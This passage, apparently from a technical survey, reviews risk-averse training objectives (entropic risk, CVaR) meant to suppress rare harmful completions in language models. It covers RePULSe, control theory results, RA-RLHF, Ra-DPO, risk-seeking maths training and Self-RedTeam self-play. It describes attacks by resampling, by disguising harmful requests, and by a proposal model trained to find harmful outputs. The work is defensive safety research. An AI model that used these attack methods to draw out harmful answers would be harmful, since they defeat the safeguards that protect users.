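The main experiments used two small chat models and 20,000 training prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary. A completion counted as bad if its reward fell below a fixed threshold. Zhao and colleagues chose the thresholds by reading completions, and set them low enough that most completions scoring below them were clearly very bad.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
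| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest completion | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Threshold for a bad completion | −5 | −7 |
| KL weight λ | 0.2 | 2 |
| Completions per prompt in training | 5 | 4 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 5 |
| Held-out test | 10,000 prompts, 5 completions each | 2,500 prompts, 4 completions each |

Zhao and colleagues plotted the average return of each trained model against its rate of bad completions. For each method, they drew a frontier through the configurations that no other configuration of that method beat on both measures. In Setting 1, RePULSe had the best frontier where bad completions were rarest. In Setting 2, it also improved the frontier. The competing methods included standard reinforcement learning, transforming the rewards, and using the model as its own proposal, all with twice as many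 updates as RePULSe. RePULSe's lead was larger when every method made the same number of updates. The conclusions were similar when they measured the tail by CVaR instead of a threshold.

Zhao and colleagues report the results as plots, but the CVaR levels roughly indicate how often bad completions occur. They chose these levels to cover rewards similar to those below the thresholds, which gave the worst 0.01% of completions in Setting 1 and the worst 0.3% in Setting 2. At a rate of 0.01%, the 50,000 test completions for one seed would contain only about five bad ones, so averaging over ten seeds is necessary.

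The KL penalty limits the removal of bad completions much more in Setting 2 than in Setting 1. At the optimum of the standard objective, if one completion scores d points below another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by exp(−d/λ). For a gap of 10 points, this factor is e^(−50) in Setting 1, so the standard objective would remove practically all bad completions if training could find them. In Setting 2 it is e^(−5), or about 1 in 150, so some harm remains even with perfect sampling. RePULSe's advantage over standard training in Setting 2 may therefore come partly from its objective. The comparison with the model as its own proposal avoids this ambiguity and supports the view that sampling was a bottleneck.

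A graded reward helped even though the final measure was yes-or-no. Zhao and colleagues briefly tried a target that kept only completions below the threshold, and it performed worse than the exponential target. A batch with nothing below the threshold gives the proposal no signal, whereas the exponential target always draws the proposal towards the lowest rewards found. Similarly, when they transformed the rewards, penalising every completion below −3 reduced the rate of completions below −5 more than penalising only those below −5. A developer who cares only about a yes-or-no verdict may still want a graded score to guide the search.

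A low reward doesn't always mean that a completion is harmful. The proposal learned to give harmful answers on adversarial prompts, but it tended towards nonsense on ordinary ones, such as a prompt about the benefits of drinking water. RePULSe suppresses both, so part of its training goes into suppressing answers that no attacker would want. A cost function that measured only harm would avoid this, though the proposal would then have nothing to find on many ordinary prompts.

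Zhao and colleagues also tried raising and lowering β during training and found no improvement. This is mild evidence against starting with a small β and raising it as harm rates fall, at least when training uses a proposal to find harmful completions.

### Any failure in 1,000 samples

Zhao and colleagues also measured attack success directly. They subjected 10 held-out prompts to an adversarial attack and drew 1,000 completions for each. They counted an attack as successful if any of the 1,000 completions scored below the threshold. This measure is demanding because an attack succeeds about half the time even when the prompt's harm rate is only 0.07%.

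RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate in both settings, though in Setting 2 the improvement came at larger values of α. Suppressing rare completions on the training prompts carried over to attacked prompts outside the training set, which is encouraging. But the sample is only 10 prompts, so one more success raises the rate for a seed by 10 percentage points, and extra seeds repeat the same prompts. The threshold also counts some odd completions as successes, such as one from SmolLM that named an antibiotic in answer to a question about vaccines.

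### What larger models would change

The largest model in these experiments had about a billion parameters, and the longest completions had 100 tokens. A frontier model writes far longer answers and starts with far lower harm rates, which both make harmful completions harder to find. Zhao and colleagues expect that a well-trained starting model may give the proposal little to learn from. The proposal usually starts as a copy of the model, so at a harm rate of one in a million, almost none of its first samples will be harmful. A graded cost could still guide the proposal toward very bad completions in stages, if slightly bad ones resemble them. This would not work for a harmful answer that looks like a perfect refusal until the very end.

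The strong KL penalties also favoured RePULSe. Zhao and colleagues chose them so that training would come close to convergence with limited computing power, so halving the number of updates did RePULSe little harm. With weaker penalties, RePULSe still beat the other methods when each made two passes over the data, but fell far behind when the others made four passes to its two. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake them with enough computation, as it did in the toy test. Developers of large models rarely train to convergence, so the doubled computation per update could matter more in practice.

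CVaR has the same shortage of samples in a simpler form. An estimate of CVaR at level 1/1,000 from the model's own completions uses only the worst one in every 1,000. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a learned proposal could supply these completions too, so the choice between CVaR and entropic risk doesn't depend on this shortage.

A proposal trained at scale would also be dangerous in itself, since its purpose is to produce the most harmful answers the model might still give. Zhao and colleagues note that someone could get a similar result by running ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward reversed, so the method adds no new capability. But a developer who used it on a capable model would have to protect the proposal from theft as carefully as the model itself.

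## Results from reinforcement learning

Theorists have studied exponential objectives most thoroughly in control tasks, where an agent acts repeatedly in a random environment and its losses add up. They have worked out how these objectives break down into individual time steps and how much data an agent needs to learn a risk-averse policy.

### The multiplicative Bellman equation

A *Bellman equation* expresses the value of a state in terms of the states that can follow it. For an exponential objective, it is the recursion from risk-sensitive control that multiplies where ordinary dynamic programming adds. Let Z(s) be the expected value of exp(β × remaining cost) in state s. If the agent takes action a at cost c(s, a) and lands in a random next state s′, then

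Z(s) = exp(βc(s, a)) × E[Z(s′)].

Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives the same equation for V(s), the entropic risk of the remaining cost:

V(s) = c(s, a) + (1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))].

The multiplicative form is easier to learn from because it avoids the bias from taking the logarithm of a sample average. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021) built both algorithms in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* on this form.

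When a completion is scored only once, at the end, a developer can still apply the recursion by treating each token as an action and the text so far as the state. With a yes-or-no judge, Z is 1 + q(e^β − 1), where q is the probability that the text so far will lead to a harmful completion. Suppose a prompt has a harm rate of one in 1,000 and β is 9.12. Z grows by a factor of about 180 if the model opens by agreeing to help and q rises to 20%, and shrinks by a factor of about 9 if the model opens with a refusal and q falls to one in 100,000. A network that predicted Z could therefore show which tokens raise the risk long before the completion ends.

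A developer who trains a language model with entropic risk has to apply the exponential to the choice of token, because that is the only source of randomness. The next state is just the old text plus the new token, so the transition is deterministic. Most of the theory assumes instead that the agent picks one definite action in each state and that only the transition is random. An algorithm that averaged over tokens in the ordinary way and applied entropic risk only to transitions would therefore be risk-neutral for a language model. The equations of Granados and Pacheco avoid this by taking the exponential average over actions as well.

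### Whole-return and recursive risk

There are two ways to apply entropic risk to a process with many steps. *Whole-return* risk is the entropic risk of an episode's total cost. To compute *recursive* risk, one takes the entropic risk of the remaining cost at every step and passes the result back to the step before. The two definitions give the same number if all costs count equally, as the second equation above shows.

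They come apart when later costs count for less. With a discount factor γ below 1, the recursive definition is

V(s) = c(s, a) + γ(1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))],

with the same β at every step. For whole-return risk, moving the discount inside the exponential turns β into γβ at the next step, γ²β at the one after, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the agent's risk aversion falls to 12% of its starting value after 20 steps, so the best action in a state can depend on how much time has passed. Under the recursive definition one fixed rule is optimal throughout. Bahrami and colleagues regard the two as not directly comparable, with the choice depending on the application.

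The whole-return definition of risk fits an attacker who restarts whole conversations. Keeping the worst of n conversations shifts the distribution over conversations by a KL divergence of at most log n, whether the harmful turn comes early or late. In the game against an opponent penalized for divergence, whole-return risk sets the penalty per unit of divergence at 1/β in every turn. Recursive risk discounts the penalty along with the harm, so the opponent is penalized less for changing later turns. Discounting makes little sense here because dangerous instructions are just as dangerous in the tenth turn as in the first, and without it the two definitions agree.

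The attack budget still depends on whether the attacker can regenerate individual replies. Suppose an attack requires the model to slip on three consecutive turns, each with probability 1%. An attacker with about 1,000 completions can run 333 full conversations and succeeds with probability 0.03%. An attacker who can retry each turn 333 times before moving on succeeds with probability 90%. This second attacker can make a conversation up to 333³ (about 37 million) times as likely, so the developer would have to choose β accordingly.

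### How much data risk aversion needs

Theorists often measure learning by *regret*, the total amount by which an agent falls short of the best policy over K episodes. The usual setting has S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent starts without knowing how actions lead to new states.

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bounds for the exponential objective. Regret grew in proportion to √K, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but with a factor of roughly e^(3|β|H²) in front. They also proved that, for large enough K and H, every algorithm has a regret of at least

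constant × ((e^(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β|) × √(T log T),

where T = KH is the total number of steps. Some exponential factor is therefore unavoidable for an algorithm whose regret grows as √T. It isn't a matter of units either, since entropic risk is on the same scale as the total reward and even an agent that learns nothing has a regret of at most KH. The exponential factor means that an agent may need an enormous number of episodes before it does provably better than that.

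The gap between H² and H in the exponents came from the analysis. The 2020 proof turned the logarithmic Bellman equation into a linear one, which multiplied the error by up to e^(|β|H) at each of the H steps. In 2021, Fei and colleagues tracked the error in Z instead, where one step multiplies it by at most e^|β|. They also made the bonus for trying unfamiliar actions shrink over the course of the episode. The factor fell to e^(|β|H). For H = 10 and |β| = 0.5, it dropped from about 10^65 to 148.

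*Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (Liang and Luo, 2022) reaches the same exponent by tracking the whole distribution of returns. It also tightens the lower bound for risk-seeking agents only, so that it agrees with the known risk-neutral bound as β tends to 0.

A developer is usually more interested in how many episodes it takes to find a good policy than in the losses along the way. A regret bound converts directly, but the conversion squares the exponential factor. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, removed the square. Let G be the largest total reward possible in one episode. To come within ε of the best entropic risk, except with probability δ, an agent in the worst case needs at least

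constant × SAH × e^(|β|G)/(β²ε²) × log(1/δ)

episodes when ε is small. Their algorithm matches this up to logarithmic factors.

The proof uses a task in which taking a particular action in a particular place and at a particular time gives slightly better odds of reaching a good final state than anything else. The task is hardest for a risk-neutral agent when those odds are near one half, and for a risk-averse agent when failure is very rare, with a probability of about e^(−|β|H). Failures this rare still affect the entropic risk, but the agent has to wait a long time to see one. This worst case is realistic because a mostly safe language model is in much the same position.

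Two papers from late 2026 cover recursive risk with discounting, where 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the episode length. In October, Bahrami and colleagues studied learning with a *generative model*, a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action. The number of samples needed grows with e^(|β|/(1−γ)). This exponential factor matches an earlier lower bound, leaving only a polynomial gap. With γ = 0.99, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the factor by about 22,000.

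In November, *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) addressed learning from a fixed dataset that the agent cannot add to. Its algorithm estimates the environment from the data and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the data are thin, so the agent avoids actions it knows little about. The number of samples needed includes the same exponential factor, which the paper proves is unavoidable in the worst case. It also grows with a coverage coefficient, roughly the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some state and how often that action in that state appears in the dataset. Logs from a model that rarely refused would therefore be a poor basis for learning when to refuse.

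| Result | What it bounds | Exponential factor, upper bound | Exponential factor, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues, 2020 | Regret | e^(3\|β\|H²) | e^(\|β\|H/2) |
| Fei and colleagues, 2021 | Regret | e^(\|β\|H) | none new |
| Liang and Luo | Regret | e^(\|β\|H) | e^(\|β\|H/6), risk-seeking only |
| Essakine and Vernade | Episodes to find a good policy | e^(\|β\|G) | e^(\|β\|G) |
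| Bahrami and colleagues, October 2026 | Simulator samples | e^(\|β\|/(1−γ)) | e^(\|β\|/(1−γ)) |
| Bahrami and colleagues, November 2026 | Size of a fixed dataset | e^(\|β\|/(1−γ)) | e^(\|β\|/(1−γ)) |

These factors need not be prohibitive for a completion of several thousand tokens, because the exponent in the result of Essakine and Vernade depends on the total reward and not on the number of steps. If a judge scores each completion once, between 0 and 1, then G is 1 at any length and the factor is e^β. A developer who sets β = log n for an attacker with n draws therefore gets a factor of n.

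A direct calculation for a single prompt gives the same form. When the harm rate is e^(−β), estimating the entropic risk with a standard error of ε takes about e^β/(4β²ε²) completions. For ε = 0.05, that is about 590 completions at β = 5 and 11,000 at β = 9.12, the value the mean rule gives for 1,000 draws.

The lower bounds also assume that the agent doesn't know the probabilities of random events and can learn them only by observation, which isn't true of language models. There, only the judge's verdict on a completion is unknown, so a developer can use importance sampling. If the proposal were the tilted distribution itself, every weighted sample would equal E[exp(βC)], and one sample would be enough. Learned proposals, such as the one in RePULSe, only approximate that distribution. No theorem here establishes how hard it is to find a good proposal, but the exponential lower bounds don't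 rule out finding one.

### Experiments where the agent can avoid the noise

Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, began with a portfolio of 30 independent assets whose expected returns ran from 0.5 to 4. The assets with higher returns were also more volatile. They trained at β = 0.1, 1, 5 and 10, with ten random seeds, and returns became steadier but lower as β rose. In the ideal portfolios, calculated here from the paper's stated figures, the standard deviation falls from about 1.4 at β = 0.1 to 0.35 at β = 10, while the mean return falls from about 3.9 to 3.0.

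The second task was a simplified badminton shot, in which the agent chose the racket speed and random noise disturbed it. More risk-averse agents hit more softly and their shots varied less in where they landed, but the penalty (the distance from the target) did not become clearly less variable. Shots by extremely risk-averse agents fell short of the target.

On a simulated robot arm, risk-averse policies trained at β = 1 or 2 had a higher average reward than the risk-neutral policy. They also hit harder, whereas in the simple version risk-averse policies hit more softly. With five seeds, the results were too noisy to show whether the reward had become less variable. Nass and colleagues did not test the risk-averse policies on changed dynamics, and the controller they successfully moved from simulation to the real robot was risk-neutral.

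They blame part of the trouble on exploration, because their agents learned by trying random variations of their own behaviour, which made the reward more variable. In a one-dimensional example, a risk-averse update always reduced exploration, which can make an agent settle too early on a poor policy. In a language model, an attacker exploits the randomness that a robot needs only for learning, so risk-averse training is partly meant to reduce it. But the same early settling could leave the model with a bland answer when a safe and useful one was available.

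Granados and Pacheco used larger tasks. They first trained agents to cross a ten-by-ten grid with a cliff, where one move in five went in a random direction. Risk-averse agents took a longer path away from the edge. At β = 10, however, the estimated values grew extremely large and the agent never reached its destination. Such large values are expected at this β, since a total cost of 10 already gives exp(100), or about 10^43.

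The paper's main test used three simulated robots (Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant) that could earn reward by running left or right. The reward on one side included random noise with a mean of zero, while the dynamics were unchanged. Over ten seeds, the method kept the robots mostly out of the noisy region, with returns comparable to those of other risk-averse methods. It used small risk parameters, between 0.0025 and 0.05, and a network that predicts the logarithm of Z to keep the numbers manageable. The comparison included no risk-neutral agent, so it doesn't show how much mean return was lost. A large loss was unlikely because a robot could earn the same expected reward on the quiet side. A language model often has no equally good alternative, as when the only sure way to avoid a harmful answer is to refuse a legitimate question.

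### Experiments with changed dynamics

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) tested robustness by changing the dimensions of the system after training. They trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a moving cart, then tested them on poles from 0.2 to 0.8. They also trained agents to swing up a two-link pendulum with a first link of length 1.0, then tested them with first links from 0.7 to 1.3. Each result combined ten training runs of up to a few thousand episodes with 1,000 test episodes.

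At the pole length used in training, average returns did not differ significantly between risk-averse and risk-neutral agents. When the pole length changed, the risk-neutral agents' average return over their worst 10% of episodes fell quickly, while the risk-averse agents held up over a wider range of lengths. The gain was smaller on the pendulum, where one of the two risk-averse algorithms helped only with small changes.

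It is less clear that risk aversion caused the gain in robustness. Risk-seeking agents, trained with the opposite sign of β, also became more robust in several of the tests, though less so. One of the risk-averse cart-pole agents used β = 0.001. The task gives one point per step and the discount factor was 0.99, so the discounted return can't exceed 100. At this β, entropic risk can differ from the mean return by at most about 1.25 points, and usually differs by much less, so optimizing it instead of the mean should hardly change which policy is best.

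A likelier explanation is that the exponential changed how the agents learned. Noorani and colleagues point out that it acts as a built-in baseline, which reduces noise in the updates. On the pendulum, the ordinary method failed without a baseline, but with one it did about as well as the risk-sensitive methods. On the cart, one risk-neutral agent took 5,000 episodes to match what risk-sensitive agents achieved in 2,000. The tasks were also small, with networks of 16 or 64 hidden units. When Granados and Pacheco ran the actor-critic version of the risk-sensitive method on their three robots, it did worse than their own method on all three.

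Greenberg and colleagues showed in 2022 that a CVaR policy gradient can discard the episodes in which the agent has found a better strategy, because it learns only from the worst episodes in a batch. They began training with little risk aversion and increased it gradually, while using a separate sampler to choose difficult conditions for the training episodes. This improved the worst returns in maze, driving and resource-allocation tasks. They aimed to improve those returns under the original conditions, not under changed dynamics. Their method pairs a pessimistic sampler with a less pessimistic learner, much as RePULSe combines a proposal that favors harmful outputs with an ordinary reward loss.

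### Noise the policy can remove

In all these tasks, some of the randomness belongs to the environment. An investor can't make an asset less volatile and has to give up some expected return for a steadier one, so the best portfolio depends on β. For a single prompt, all the randomness in a language model's output comes from its own sampling, so a policy that always produced the least harmful completion would have the lowest mean harm and the lowest entropic risk at every β. The choice of β matters only because of other constraints, such as the KL penalty or the loss of helpfulness. The control experiments vary none of these, so their figures for lost return don't predict how much performance a language model would lose through risk aversion.

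Another difference is that harmful completions become rarer as training succeeds, whereas an agent that walks near a cliff keeps slipping at the same rate, because training doesn't change the wind or the ground. Results on numerical stability and on the data needed to see rare failures therefore carry over better than results on which policy a given β selects. If anything, the stability and data results understate the difficulty late in training.

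The noise in these experiments also wasn't chosen to do damage. The pole lengths came from a fixed range, and the random rewards came from a normal distribution. But an attacker who resamples selects the worst outcome every time. The closest match to these control tasks is an AI agent that browses the web or runs programs, since it acts over many steps and can't control what comes back. The recursion over steps is useful again for such an agent, but an attacker may have written the web page it reads to make it fail.

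## Results from language-model training

Experiments on language models are more relevant to a resampling attacker than experiments on robots and pole-balancing. Apart from RePULSe, safety work on these models has mostly used CVaR. The largest trials of the exponential objective have been in mathematics, where researchers used it with the opposite sign to make rare correct answers more common.

### CVaR over the completions of a prompt

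Chaudhary and colleagues introduced risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF) in 2024. For each prompt, the method samples several completions, ranks them by reward and updates the model on the lowest-ranked ones. This optimises the CVaR of the reward at a fixed level α, the fraction of completions used in the update. The expected worst of n draws is close to CVaR at level 1/n, so training at level 0.1 suits defence against an attacker with about 10 draws.

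A developer who expects a larger budget has to retrain at a smaller α. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to retrain by making α an input to the model. At each training step, the program picks values of α at random from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and samples 32 completions per prompt. A small network converts α into weights on five sets of adjustments to the attention layers. These additions increase the smallest model's parameter count by about 1%.

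They also replace the ranking with a learned threshold. For a harm cost C, CVaR at level α equals

min over η of η + (1/α) E[max(C − η, 0)],

and the best η is the cost that only a fraction α of completions exceed. A second network predicts η from the prompt and the level, so the program can tell whether a completion belongs to the tail without ranking it against others. This could help with large attack budgets. A batch of 32 completions will rarely contain one from the worst 0.1%, but a threshold learned over many prompts could recognise such a completion when it appeared. It would not make one appear more often.

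Liu, Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters to write positive film reviews, non-toxic text and harmless answers to dangerous requests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on the dangerous requests. For each test prompt, they sampled 64 completions and averaged the scores of the worst 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The table gives some of their results for the smallest model.

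| Training | Harmlessness score, worst 20% | Harmlessness score, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF at level 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| RA-RLHF at level 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.105 | 0.086 |
| Level as an input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.105 | 0.083 |

The two RA-RLHF models are about equally toxic over the worst 80% of their completions, but the one trained at the stricter level is only a little over a third as toxic over the worst 20%. Taken at face value, this is what a risk measure should achieve. On film reviews, the stricter level raised the score for the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the score for the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79.

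The published figures can't all be right. The film-review score is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. But if the worst 20% of completions average 0.29 and the worst 80% average 0.89, the completions between the 20th and 80th percentiles must average 1.09. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, all 60 scores for the RA-RLHF baselines equal the corresponding scores on the 70-million-parameter model plus a constant (0.05 for harmlessness, 0.01 for reviews and 0.005 for toxicity). On the Llama model, 18 of the 20 harmlessness scores are exactly 0.11 higher than on the smallest model, and the other two are 0.12 higher. Separate training runs on such different models would not normally produce this pattern. Until someone explains it, the results for the larger models don't count as replications, and the results for the smallest model need repeating too.

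In a separate check, the language model Gemma 4 31B rated the safety of answers. On dangerous requests, RA-RLHF models each trained for one level won between 52.5% and 56.4% of comparisons against the single model with a variable level. The single model is more convenient but seems slightly less safe.

None of the three tasks measures helpfulness or wrongful refusals. In the published examples, the level seems to affect what a refusal contains more than whether the model refuses. When asked how to poison an employer, the 2.8-billion-parameter model declined at all four levels shown, but at level 0.8 it added that a licensed professional should supervise any such attempt.

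The strictest level used in training, 0.1, is also a hundred times larger than the level of 0.001 that corresponds to an attacker with 1,000 draws. Liu, Wu and colleagues prove that performance at levels between the trained ones falls short of the best possible by at most ε + 2Lh, where ε is the shortfall at the trained levels, h is the largest gap between them and L limits how fast CVaR can change with the level. But L contains a term proportional to 1/α, where α is the smallest level covered, so lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 makes that term 100 times larger. To keep the same guarantee, the trained levels would have to be much closer together at the strict end.

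They note that no accepted procedure exists for choosing the level α. Against resampling, the rule α = 1/n provides one, if the developer can estimate n. They also warn that someone could make the model less cautious by selecting a laxer level, and they recommend restricting the range available to users. In a system that faces attackers, the developer would have to set the level itself, perhaps lowering it for accounts that keep repeating a refused request.

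### Risk measured token by token

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) applies risk measures to each token. Its method, Ra-DPO, builds on a version of direct preference optimisation that penalises drift from the reference model at every position. The ordinary penalty is the KL divergence between the reference model's distribution over the next token z and the trained model's, which is the average of log(π_ref(z)/π(z)) under the reference model. Ra-DPO replaces this average with CVaR or entropic risk.

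If drift counts as a cost, the entropic version of the penalty at one position is

(1/β) log E_ref[(π_ref(z)/π(z))^β],

which is the Rényi divergence of order 1 + β. Risk aversion here means particular concern about large drift, whether or not the drift has anything to do with harm. It could even hinder safety training. The ratio π_ref/π is largest for tokens that the trained model has made much rarer than they were in the reference model, and a token that opens a harmful answer should be one of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective against harmful or toxic content. For that purpose they suggest bringing risk measures into methods with a separate model of harm, such as Safe RLHF.

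The Ra-DPO experiments used GPT-2 Large, trained on film reviews, and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Ra-DPO usually drifted less from the reference model than the risk-neutral token-level method did, and it predicted human preferences about as well or better. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, the two versions of Ra-DPO had win rates of 53.5% and 52.1%, against 52.2% for the best risk-neutral alternative, with errors of almost 2 points. These win rates are hard to accept as a measure of quality because the opponent was a preview version of GPT-4 and the evaluation relied on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The experiments did not measure harmful completions, repeated attempts or wrongful refusals.

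Applying a risk measure to harm at every token raises a further difficulty, because the protection that a given risk level provides can depend heavily on the length of the answer. CVaR at level 0.95 lets an imaginary opponent multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/0.95 at each token. These factors compound to about 169 over 100 tokens, which is the most an attacker with 169 draws could multiply an outcome's probability, and to more than 10^22 over 1,000 tokens. Entropic risk avoids this problem because, without discounting, applying it token by token gives the same result as applying it to the whole completion.

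### Risk-seeking training in mathematics

Jiang and colleagues ran the largest of these trials of the exponential objective. Their method, RS-GRPO, is the risk-seeking version of per-prompt entropic risk. They trained five models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. On five of the six, they sampled 1,024 answers per problem to measure pass@k over a wide range of k. The table gives averages over all six benchmarks for three of the models.

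| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, RS-GRPO | Pass@32, before training | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4% | 21.3% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6% | 28.6% | 28.7% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7% | 30.3% | 38.4% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

When k exceeded 256, all three of these models performed worse after ordinary GRPO training than before it, but better after RS-GRPO. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RS-GRPO improved on GRPO but did not beat the original model at large k. Changing only how training weighs each answer can affect results over hundreds of samples while barely affecting results on the first.

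The best value of β was smaller than the number of samples would suggest. Jiang and colleagues tried 0, 2, 4 and 8 on the two Qwen2.5-Math models and recommend 2. With yes-or-no rewards, the objective at β = 2 is a weighted average of pass@k in which the mean k is about 3 and values of 32 or more get only about 0.1% of the weight. Raising the mean to 32 would require β ≈ 5.1. With larger β, the models solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average reward grew more slowly. A developer training against harm may likewise find that the β implied by the attack budget does not train best.

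On the 7-billion-parameter model, two methods that target pass@k directly scored 51.0% and 49.8% at pass@32, against 48.3% for RS-GRPO, but their pass@1 was about 2 points lower. RS-GRPO's compromise between the two metrics is expected, because its objective averages over many values of k. On the smaller Math model, however, the unbiased estimator from *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, which also targets pass@k, scored 36.6% at pass@32, below ordinary GRPO. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to weights that are never negative, which they say led the model to commit too early to a few kinds of answer. The equivalent estimator for harm might also have practical problems.

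They also prove that a single ordinary training step can make the best answer less likely if the model's answers include a common one that is better than average but not the best. A large enough β prevents this, although beyond some point a still larger β makes the improvement smaller. This result does carry over to safety, because for small steps the same argument holds for harm with the signs reversed.

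Suppose 40% of a model's completions are harmless, 59.9% are partly harmful (cost 0.5) and 0.1% are fully harmful (cost 1), and the model is a single softmax over these three. A small step of ordinary training raises the probability of the fully harmful completion by about 2.3% of its value per unit of step size. Most of the update suppresses the common, partly harmful completion, and some of the freed probability goes to the worst one. With the exponential objective, the rise is only 0.8% at β = 5, and at β = 10 the probability falls by 2.4%. This advantage applies to prompts on which the model already behaves badly. If the probabilities were 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, ordinary training would also lower the probability of the fully harmful completion.

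### Risk aversion across questions

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the apparently opposite result that risk-averse training improves mathematical reasoning and risk-seeking training harms it. The method bundles answers to five different questions and adds up their scores, so each bundle scores from 0 to 5. The training objective gives extra weight to bundles in the lowest 20% of scores, ordinary weight to the middle 60% and none to the top 20%.

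A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RiskPO averaged 46.7% at pass@1 on six difficult benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the best competing method and 40.4% for GRPO. Some of the individual gains are small in absolute terms. For example, the lead of 33.3% over 26.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination amounts to two more correct answers out of 30. On two other benchmarks, RiskPO's lead over GRPO widened as the number of attempts rose from 1 to 16. The average training reward was almost the same under both methods, and the improvement appeared mainly in the lowest-scoring bundles.

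Ren and colleagues then reversed the objective to favour high-scoring bundles. The risk-seeking version learned faster for the first 50 steps, but then improved only from 52% to 54% on MATH, an easier benchmark, while the risk-averse version improved from 52% to 56%. The risk-seeking model's answers also quickly became less varied.

The two papers' results are consistent because RS-GRPO and RiskPO apply opposite risk preferences to different outcomes, and both shift training towards difficult questions. RS-GRPO is risk-seeking over the answers to a single question, which gives more weight to questions that the model rarely gets right. RiskPO is risk-averse over bundles of questions, so it gives more weight to low-scoring bundles, which contain more of the questions that the model gets wrong. The risk-seeking version of RiskPO shifts training towards easy questions instead.

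Describing a safety objective as "risk-averse" is just as incomplete unless the developer says whether the risk is among completions or among prompts, because the two kinds of aversion favour opposite prompts. Neither paper tests aversion to risk among the completions of each prompt, which per-prompt entropic risk uses against a resampling attacker.

### Limits of the mathematical evidence

Training on correct answers gets easier as it succeeds, because the model produces more correct answers to learn from. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a batch of 16 answers has a 15% chance of including a correct one. Once training has raised the success rate to 10%, that chance is 81%. Training against harm gets harder as harmful completions become rarer. Lowering a harm rate from 1% to 0.1% cuts the chance that a batch of 16 includes a harmful completion from 15% to 1.6%. A method can therefore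 work very well for training on correct answers and still fail at training against harm.

RS-GRPO produced more distinct final answers per problem than GRPO, and Ren and colleagues count the greater randomness of RiskPO's answers as a success. This variety helps with mathematics, but it has no clear value to a defender because a resampling attacker can exploit it.

Some of the gain in pass@k came with less reliability on easy problems. When Jiang and colleagues compared RS-GRPO with GRPO problem by problem, 8% of problems went from no correct answers to a success rate of up to 40%, while 3% went the other way. But 3% of problems went from always correct to sometimes wrong, and only 1% did the reverse. In mathematics, solving new problems is worth a few extra failures on easy ones. A safety developer would need to know which requests had become less safe, because an attacker may try the ones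 where the model is weakest.

The mathematical results also depend on a checker that compares final answers with known solutions and makes fewer mistakes than a harm judge. A model can always reduce harm by refusing more requests, which makes it less helpful, but solving harder math problems involves no such tradeoff. The mathematics benchmarks therefore can't show whether training with a risk-sensitive objective makes a model safer while keeping it helpful.

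### Better prompts through self-play

A developer can also keep the objective risk-neutral and train on harder prompts. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to make its purpose less obvious, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. After the defender responds, a judge model decides whether the rewritten request and the response were harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. The defender earns reward for avoiding harm, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns reward when the defender fails. Including harmless requests prevents the defender from succeeding by refusing everything.

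The experiments used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, trained on 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. Training also included ordinary supervised training on responses from the original model, to preserve the models' conversational ability. A defender was also trained on a fixed set of attack prompts, with the same supervised data. The table compares the results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

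| Measure | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak disguised requests | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest disguised requests | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Attack success, HarmBench disguised requests | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
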